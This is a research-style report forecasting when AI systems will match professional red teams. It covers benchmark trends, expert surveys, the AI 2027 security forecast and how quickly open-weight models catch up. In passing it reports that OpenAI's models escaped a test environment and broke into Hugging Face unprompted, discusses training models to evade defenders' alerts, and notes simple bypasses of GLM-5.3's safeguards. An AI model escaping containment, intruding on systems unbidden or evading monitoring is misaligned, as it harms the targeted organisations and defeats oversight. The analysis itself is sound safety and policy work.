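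The better argument for a short delay is that developers could train models to be stealthy. The designers of a simulated network can see the defenders' alerts, which an intruder can't, so they could score a model on how few it sets off. The delay would last several years only if this training didn't carry over to real networks, or if nobody with enough computing power wanted to do it. AI companies may be reluctant to teach models to hide, but companies that sell automated red teaming have an obvious reason to try.

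The flat evasion score is evidence that stealth doesn't improve automatically with other skills. But it comes from one pair of models, and hacking abilities have jumped before. In February the best model couldn't finish The Last Ones, and by May another finished it in six of ten attempts. A delay of a year or more seems plausible on this evidence, but a confident forecast of a delay of many years would need flat scores from several more generations of models.

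### Defenders use AI too

The defenders that an AI system has to beat in 2028 will not be those of 2026. Under METR's curve, an attacker's log-odds of success rise by $\beta$ with each doubling of its time horizon, or by $\beta/D$ a month. If better defence lowers them by $g$ a month, an attacker that needs to gain $G$ will take

$$\frac{G}{\beta/D - g}$$

months. With the same values of $\beta$ and $D$ as before, going from a 10% success rate to 50% takes about 17 months against defenders who never improve. It takes 34 months if defence improves half as fast as attack, and it never happens if they improve equally fast.

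Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to make roughly equal progress, because both can use the same models. They cite an earlier study of attack-and-defence competitions that found no statistically significant difference between AI agents' performance on the two sides. Their own defensive agents that controlled a whole network cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per one-hour session. At that rate, running one all year would cost between about $11,000 and $56,000, and it might give smaller firms the night-time cover they lack.

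Chismon is more pessimistic. He argues, as Martin reports, that defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and that a mistake on a live system can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. The defenders that cut off all 30 machines illustrate the problem, since they got a perfect score on the test. Chismon says organisations can't yet rely on agentic defence and should keep improving their security by traditional means.

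Governments are trying to change this. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across British government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages attacking and defending agents working in pairs, which could operate without human intervention. In the United States, the cyber security agency CISA has called for faster containment of AI intrusions (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Some of the improvement doesn't depend on autonomous defenders. By September, software makers had spent months issuing patches at record rates, which makes networks harder to enter even when nobody is watching them.

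Better defence doesn't necessarily delay parity, because it makes the professionals' work harder too. Suppose human testers reach the objective in 50% of attempts and an AI system in 20%. If new defences halve the odds for both, the rates fall to 33% and 11%, but the AI system's odds are still a quarter of the humans', so the date when it catches up would stay the same.

That date would move if the new defences affected AI systems and human testers differently. Monitoring that picks out rapid, repetitive activity would probably catch AI systems more often than patient human testers. Professional red teams can also use AI, and a fully autonomous system would then have to match skilled people working with similar models. A forecast for Level 3 or Level 4 should therefore specify which year's defenders the system faces and whether the human team may use AI.

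## What did experts and forecasters expect, and were they right?

No published survey seems to have asked security experts when AI will match professional red teams. The closest ones asked about individual tasks, current abilities or the damage that attacks might cause. Forecasts of AI's hacking ability have mostly been too low. A group of 421 forecasters expected the best score on Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag tasks, to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. There is much less evidence that forecasts of damage have been too high, because few of their target dates have passed.

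### Surveys of security experts

Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closest to asking when AI would match professional red teams. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, they asked researchers and practitioners how soon AI would automate cybersecurity tasks, and whether it would help attackers or defenders more. But forecasts for separate tasks don't establish when AI could carry out a whole operation. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did very well on Irregular's single tasks but poorly on its multi-stage scenarios.

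The sample was also small. Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 finished it, and at most 46 people answered any one question. Potter and colleagues had emailed it to people they knew in the field and asked them to pass it on.

Respondents expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five years and 0.46% within ten. There were too few answers to distinguish the last figure from an even balance. If the respondents are right, attackers have the greatest advantage now, and defended networks will become harder to break into relative to undefended ones. Better defences would delay the date when AI matches red teams only if they hindered AI systems more than people.

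*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Only 42 of them, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the cyber section. Of those, 82% thought AI agents could already match human experts on specific cyber tasks, and 92% thought agents working on their own could find software flaws faster than experts.

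The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview but before GPT-6 Astra. The answers fit the benchmark results of the time, when the best models solved most expert-level hacking puzzles. But "specific tasks" doesn't cover linking tasks together, which is what makes an intrusion hard, and the respondents were describing the present rather than making a forecast. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so people who already took AI risks seriously were probably over-represented.

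The same survey did ask when respondents expected a broader milestone, "AGI-like" systems (artificial general intelligence). About 63% expected them by 2032 and 80% by 2035. A system that can match people at most intellectual work should be able to run a remote intrusion, so these dates are closer to a latest date for parity than to a best guess. Hacking ability could arrive years earlier, as it already has for many single tasks.

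These dates also need some caution because many people find it hard to give dates for set probabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such systems. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. Two more seem to have reversed the labels.

### SaferAI's Delphi study

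SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, instead asked experts how much more likely a real attack is to succeed if an AI system can solve a given benchmark task. This lets one person predict when models will reach a certain score and another estimate how much that score raises the chance of a successful attack.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

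The experts considered one scenario, in which an experienced criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and five from BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each task, the experts imagined that the criminals had an AI system that could solve that task and any easier one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two.

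Some of the questions concerned the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the cost of the damage. Others concerned each stage of the attack, such as gaining access or moving to another machine. If $B$ is the benchmark task that the AI system can solve and $s_i$ is success at stage $i$, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

The experts had to estimate each stage's chance of success assuming the previous one had worked. Small disagreements grow when these estimates are multiplied. An 80% chance at each of six stages gives the whole attack a 26% chance of success, while 70% at each stage gives it 12%.

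The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured, for each expert, the correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from that average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did.

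Participants disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success at each stage, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. When the researchers combined the human estimates into a total risk, a few very large values pulled the average above three-quarters of the individual values. A forecaster who quotes only that average would be reporting the views of the most alarmed participants.

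Because human estimates take weeks or months to collect, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one.

The agreement on probabilities makes the model a less expensive substitute for a panel, but it doesn't show that either was right, because both may have relied on the same published evidence. The model also made the logical mistake of estimating that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, and it did so more often than people did. One expert also erred, giving an estimate a third the size of the figure for attackers without AI.

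The choice of benchmarks is the main weakness for predicting red-team ability. Cybench measures performance on single puzzles, so the experts had to guess how puzzle-solving translates into a complete attack. That link proved weak when Mythos Preview later nearly saturated Cybench but failed most of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios.

One part of the model's reasoning has held up, though. For a separate scenario involving an attack on large infrastructure, Murray and colleagues argued that the AI systems of late 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. Mythos Preview wrote full exploits for about half of the browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. Murray and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as forecasts.

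### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, came with much more specific predictions. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted the hacking ability of the best model, released or not, inside the leading American AI company. His "hacking horizon" is how long a top team of five professionals would need for tasks that the AI system completes in half of its attempts, at no greater cost than the team's.

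The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Top hackers matched on an eight-hour job | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | Under 1 | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1 | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 3 | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 15 | 1.8 months |
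| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 250 | 1.0 months |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 100,000 | 0.4 months |

The figures up to December 2026 are close to an ordinary exponential trend, with almost the same doubling time as the 4.7 months AISI later measured. Dean got them by extending the rise in Cybench scores and assuming that real hacking tasks take about five times as long as competition puzzles, because a team usually has to try several approaches before one works. From 2027, the forecast depends on AI systems speeding up AI research, first fivefold and eventually a thousandfold.

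The early part of the forecast has been fairly accurate. Dean predicted a Cybench score of 80% by the end of 2025, and the best published score by then was 82%. The match is partly luck, since he was predicting the score of an internal model with ten attempts at each task. His prediction of 100% by December 2026 was too cautious, because Mythos Preview, announced in April, had essentially saturated the test by June.

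His horizons are harder to check because nobody has timed five-person teams. If five people divide the work perfectly, 50 minutes of team time is about four hours of one person's time. On Dean's trend, that horizon would have grown to about 5.6 hours by February 2026, which is between the 3.1 and 10.5 hours that Lyptus Research measured for GPT-5.3 Codex, depending on the token budget.

By the same conversion, Dean expected that in December 2026 models would be able to do hacking tasks that take one person 25 hours. By May, a model could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network that takes a person 20 hours, in most of its attempts. That suggests his forecast was several months too late here as well, although one weakly defended network isn't a representative sample of hacking tasks.

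The European minimum for a professional engagement is 1,440 hours of work, or 288 hours for a team of five. Dean's forecast implies that the horizon will reach 288 hours in about July 2027, 13 months before METR's current software trend would. Almost all of this difference comes from the predicted acceleration, which hasn't yet been tested.

The column for top hackers needs a correction. Dean defines it as the size of the team that an AI system could replace on 95% of tasks, but he calculates it from the horizon at which the system succeeds only half the time. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as in the earlier examples, then on METR's curve the 95% horizon is about one-thirtieth of the 50% horizon. This would reduce the August 2027 figure from 250 hackers to about eight.

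Correcting this would delay Dean's dates after August 2027 by only about two months, because he expects the horizon to be doubling every two weeks by then. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the same correction would add almost two years. Requiring reliability therefore causes a long delay on an ordinary trend but a short one if the acceleration happens. This forecast and slower ones disagree mainly about whether it will.

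Dean also used a January 2025 poll of ten security professionals. They thought an AI system would need a horizon of about 271 days to take over its own servers in a data centre protected against state-sponsored hackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment when the longest measured horizons were still in hours or days. This doesn't refute the poll, because a test environment isn't a data centre with that level of protection, but it shows that a model may escape from a real system long before it can defeat the best-defended one.

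### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The best Cybench score was 35% when they made their predictions. Their median forecast was that it would rise 27 points in a year, but it rose 47.

Gains near the top of a test are usually harder than gains in the middle, so comparing the odds of success is fairer than comparing percentages. By that measure, the forecasters expected only about half the progress that occurred. If the odds grew at a steady rate, models reached 62% after about six months instead of twelve.

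These forecasters weren't sceptics about AI, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for their mistake, based on the few dozen forecasters who explained their answers. Some thought Cybench was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny.

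The second reason is a mistake about publicity, which also matters for predictions about red teams because a forecast that depends on a published result can fail even if an AI system has the ability. For example, AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 13 November 2026 but didn't publish the results until 1 December.

Cybench was the forecasters' largest underestimate. Of their forecasts for the other four benchmarks, two were nearly right, one was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use, and one was seven points too high on a programming test. These results give some reason to suspect that forecasts of hacking ability are too late, but it would be a mistake to halve every forecast of AI progress.

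The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from Low to Medium during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 60% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. A version of the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, also resolved yes, but it adds little evidence because only eight people made predictions.

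OpenAI also raised its ratings for two other risks. The forecasters had put the chances of those increases at 30% and 65%. If the three increases were independent, the forecasters' estimates imply about a 12% chance of all three happening. This is weak evidence that the forecasters generally underestimated the chance of risk ratings rising.

None of them had to predict how far OpenAI's cyber rating would rise. It went from Low, the bottom of the company's original scale, at the end of 2024 to Critical, the top, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI changed its definitions during that time, so the levels aren't exactly comparable.

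### Official assessments

Official reports usually describe what AI can do now, but readers often treat them as forecasts for the next year or two. The October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, reported that AI systems had significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance.

That was a fair description, because people still made the critical decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected a month earlier. But a model completed The Last Ones only six months after the update, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face nine months after it, without anyone telling them to.

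Potter and colleagues reviewed research and incident reports published up to August 2025 and similarly concluded that AI "can write simple exploits but cannot craft exploit chains". By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra built an exploit chain that escaped from a hardened browser.

Neither assessment predicted when the weakness would disappear, so neither was wrong as a forecast, but both were out of date within about a year. A company planning its defences several years ahead would have been badly misled if it had assumed the weakness would last.

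AISI had better access to the evidence than almost anyone, and it was surprised too. It said it had expected Zero Energy, its hardened simulated network, to last much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, did so reliably. AISI's statement didn't include a date, so the size of its error is unknown.

The surprise is still evidence that experts underestimated the models, because AISI knew the network's design and had tested earlier models on similar networks. It is weaker evidence than if the network had worked as intended, because part of the surprise may come from the setup error that gave models too much access. AISI couldn't have taken that error into account when it planned the test.

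### Forecasts of damage

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public about harm from AI. It did not ask them when AI will reach a given level of hacking skill. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the causes.

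The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of 16% for an event by that year, which includes accidents and military systems as well as hacking.

The survey also included a question about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

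| Median expert forecast of losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Average growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |

Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than the experts expected even with rapid AI progress. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

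These losses are also a poor measure of intrusion. Many respondents expected the growth to come from AI-assisted deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages. Losses could triple without any AI system breaking into a corporate network, or stay flat while AI systems became as good as red teams.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters on worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. Respondents to the survey by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, considered a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write "elite exploits" that take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

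In that world, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was about three times as high as without the ability. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The respondents answered in 2025, before Mythos Preview, and didn't say when AI would reach this level, so a year without such a worm wouldn't prove them wrong unless the ability had become widespread.

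In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters gave a final probability of 4% that such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The threshold for disruption was fairly low, since a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million could count, but the question resolved no.

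The 4% forecast pointed to the right outcome, but it isn't a demanding test, because it was the last estimate before the question closed, when little time was left for an attack to happen. The question also required a credible source to attribute the attack to a state and report that AI had played a substantial part, so an attack that nobody recognised as AI-assisted would not have counted.

Small details of wording can decide other forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

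### Were capability forecasts late and damage forecasts early?

The table lists the predictions that events have tested, at least in part.

| Prediction | Expected | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 forecasters: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too late |
| Dean: Cybench, end of 2025 | 80% | 82% | Very small |
| Dean: Cybench saturated | December 2026 | By June 2026 | Too late |
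| 421 forecasters: OpenAI raises its cyber rating in 2025 | 60% chance | Yes | Right side |
| AISI: how long Zero Energy would last | Much longer | Solved by OpenAI's next leading model | Too late |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: state attack with AI disrupts infrastructure | 4% chance | No | Right side |

The record supports the first half of the contrast. Every clear error about hacking ability was an underestimate, with models reaching the predicted level before the predicted date. But the evidence is thinner than the number of rows suggests, because several rows concern the same benchmark.

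The forecasting errors that can be identified by December 2026 are also biased toward predictions that were too late. A prediction that AI will do something in 2028 is proven too late as soon as AI does it, but a prediction that is too early can't be proven wrong until its date arrives. Dean's prediction of a 200,000-hour horizon in December 2027, for example, could still turn out to be far too early. The survey of 421 people is the best evidence because all its questions had the same deadline, so people could be wrong in either direction.

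There is little evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's effects on society. No forecast in the table predicted damage too early, and the cybercrime forecasts were below the existing trend. The closest example in the 2025 survey is that forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But the same forecasters underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting a combined $16 billion a year when the total was $30.4 billion.

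There are still good reasons to expect damage to lag behind ability, so a forecaster who is right about the models could predict the damage too early. One company can create a new hacking ability by training a model, but serious damage also requires attackers to get access to the model, choose to use it and get past defenders. If each of these steps had an independent 50% chance of happening within a year, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

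Reaching Level 2 or 3 depends mostly on what models can do, so past forecasting errors are a reason to move the forecast dates for those levels somewhat earlier. Level 4 also requires companies to let AI systems attack their live networks, repeatedly and in secret, and to compare the results with those of hired teams. Models could have the skill for some time before anyone runs enough of these tests to show it.

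## How soon do freely downloadable models follow?

Freely downloadable models have recently matched the hacking ability of the best closed models after about four to seven months. At that pace, a downloadable model would first be able to break into a network like Zero Energy between January and April 2027. That estimate assumes the lag for multi-step attacks stays within this four-to-seven-month range, which was measured partly on single tasks.

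### Why a forecast needs two dates

The strongest models aren't available to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and AISI had to switch off the Astra models' safeguards to see what they could do on Zero Energy. The date when the best restricted model reaches a given level matters to governments and to companies that want to buy automated red teaming. A company that wants to know how long it has to prepare for attackers also needs the later date when open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reach that level.

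The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests and ban users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Some attackers won't have to wait for open-weight models. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used a closed model, Claude, by disguising the work as defensive testing. A government may have private models, and a thief could steal restricted weights. Capable attackers are therefore likely to have the ability by the time open-weight models do, if not sooner.

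How soon downloadable models follow also matters to defenders outside the United States. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models as one hedge for countries that could lose access this way.

### Estimates of the lag

AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months in July 2026. It matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It compared the models on 70 of its single tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones, its weakly defended simulated network. In AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

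*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combined several hacking benchmarks and reached a similar result. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a newer estimate from Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*, based on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
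|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, single tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, single tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

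The range of four to seven months applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. The lag was also longer on the network than on single tasks, and the network result matters more for this forecast. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

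Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag differently, so Epoch AI's longer figure doesn't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, whereas AISI counts the time between the two models' releases. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so AISI's method would put it about five months behind GPT-5.4. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

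Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months is close to these lags, but it is the doubling time of hacking time horizons. At that rate, an open-weight model four months behind the best closed model would have about 61% of its time horizon, and one seven months behind would have about 43%. So an open-weight model would typically manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could, at the same success rate.

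### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
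| Complete runs of The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

One complete run shows that Kimi K3 can finish the network, but its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%.

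Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, even though it produced no full exploits for the browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. An attacker can finish The Last Ones without writing exploits that difficult, but a hardened network may require them.

### Testing the lag on Level 1

A closed model, Mythos Preview, first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months from its announcement on 7 April would put the first completion by an open-weight model between early August and early November. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a little over three months after that announcement, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights arrived as promised. The first open-weight completion therefore came slightly earlier than predicted, whether we date it by Kimi K3's release, the test or the publication of the weights.

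However, a first completion is partly a matter of luck. Mythos Preview had finished three runs in ten, but even if both models had a true success rate of 20%, they would differ by at least two successes about 39% of the time. Mythos Preview does seem to be the better model, since it averaged 22 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. Kimi K3 was closer to Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and came out in February. By AISI's method of matching similar models, Kimi K3's lag was about five months, in the middle of the predicted range.

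Level 1 requires success in at least half of several attempts. A closed model achieved this in May, and the same lag suggests an open-weight model will do so between September and December 2026. Kimi K3 fell well short. GLM-5.3 may have too, because it scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.5 finished only three runs in ten. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate, but its published hacking score comes from an exploit test, which is a poor guide to network attacks.

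### Applying the lag to Level 2

No model has formally reached Level 2, which requires success on more than one hardened network. The closest result is GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy. OpenAI had announced that model by 1 September 2026.

| Milestone | Best restricted model | Open-weight model, 4 to 7 months later | Open-weight result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | July 2026 |
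| Half of attempts on The Last Ones (Level 1) | May 2026 | September to December 2026 | Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 |
| Reliable success on Zero Energy | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | None published |
| Level 2, if GPT-6 Astra can already do it | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | None published |
| Level 2, if it needs a model released in March 2027 | March 2027 | July to October 2027 | None published |

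The fourth row is possible because a test can reveal an ability long after a model acquires it. If evaluators build a second hardened network next spring and GPT-6 Astra breaks into it, the model will have had that ability since September 2026, and open-weight models may have caught up before anyone publishes the result.

These dates assume that open-weight developers keep publishing their best models and that the lag is no longer on hardened networks than on easier tests. They also assume that both kinds of model are tested under the same conditions. If AISI corrects the setup error on Zero Energy before it tests an open-weight model, that model will face a harder network than GPT-6 Astra did. If the lag is ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, the open-weight date for Zero Energy would be July 2027.

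Epoch AI's index gives a date near the start of the range. The best closed model's score rose from 157 in March to 171 in September, when GPT-6 Astra set the high, or about 2.3 points a month. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 in mid-August. If open-weight models improve at the same pace, they will gain the 11 points needed to match GPT-6 Astra in just under five months, by about mid-January 2027.

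Results on multi-stage scenarios point to a later date. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Its average success rate was therefore at most 23%. If these are the same scenarios as in Irregular's earlier tests, that is below Mythos Preview's 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. Sol never broke into Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, and an open-weight model would have to improve a great deal to match that by January, so the second half of the range seems more likely than the first.

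Large improvements can happen quickly, though. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, closed or open, scored zero on its scenario test. It also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions and better at recovering from failed approaches.

### Sudden jumps and copying

AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A jump can lengthen the lag by months. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. If open-weight models had stayed on a steady trend four to seven months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it, catching up between March and June 2027.

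Freely downloadable models got close much sooner. By August, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares the two models' ability to build complete exploits. The researchers also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued for restricting such models, but Nathan Lambert, who has criticised warnings about open-weight models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold.

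*GLM-5.3*, the developers' description of the model, attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Hacking ability grew faster than the developers expected, and scores on exploit benchmarks more than doubled. So an open-weight developer can also improve hacking ability suddenly, without the time and expense of training a new base model.

Copying from closed models could shorten or lengthen the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may help explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. If so, a developer could copy general skills quickly but hacking skills less well, because closed models often refuse to demonstrate hacking. Restricting access to the best hacking models would then lengthen the lag for hacking in particular.

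### Can attackers afford to run them?

Running costs are unlikely to delay the open-weight date by much. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At $85 per attempt and one success in ten, each success would cost $850. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at a similar cost, about $1,000 each, in a controlled Epoch AI test.

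Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to run a model privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. An ordinary computer has far less than that, but a criminal group could rent machines with enough. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would need about a ninth as much memory.

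Freely downloadable models with this ability won't necessarily cause a wave of successful intrusions. Lambert argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the harm will look more like existing attacks speeding up than a sudden jump, partly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. He was less confident by the end of October, after a series of serious vulnerability disclosures.

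### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers could also lengthen the lag on purpose. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the original Kimi K3.

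The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but set Moonshot back by only about four weeks, assuming a steady pace of progress. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, they removed about 27% of the improvement over Kimi K3, which Moonshot had made in just over three months. The cuts could matter more in a long intrusion, where small losses of reliability at each step add up, but Moonshot's test doesn't measure that.

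Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that good at using a computer might need little extra training to recover the lost hacking skills.

An attacker might not bother with this, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Neither precaution moves the open-weight date by more than about a month. Delaying it by a year would require all the leading open-weight developers to make much deeper cuts or stop publishing their best models.
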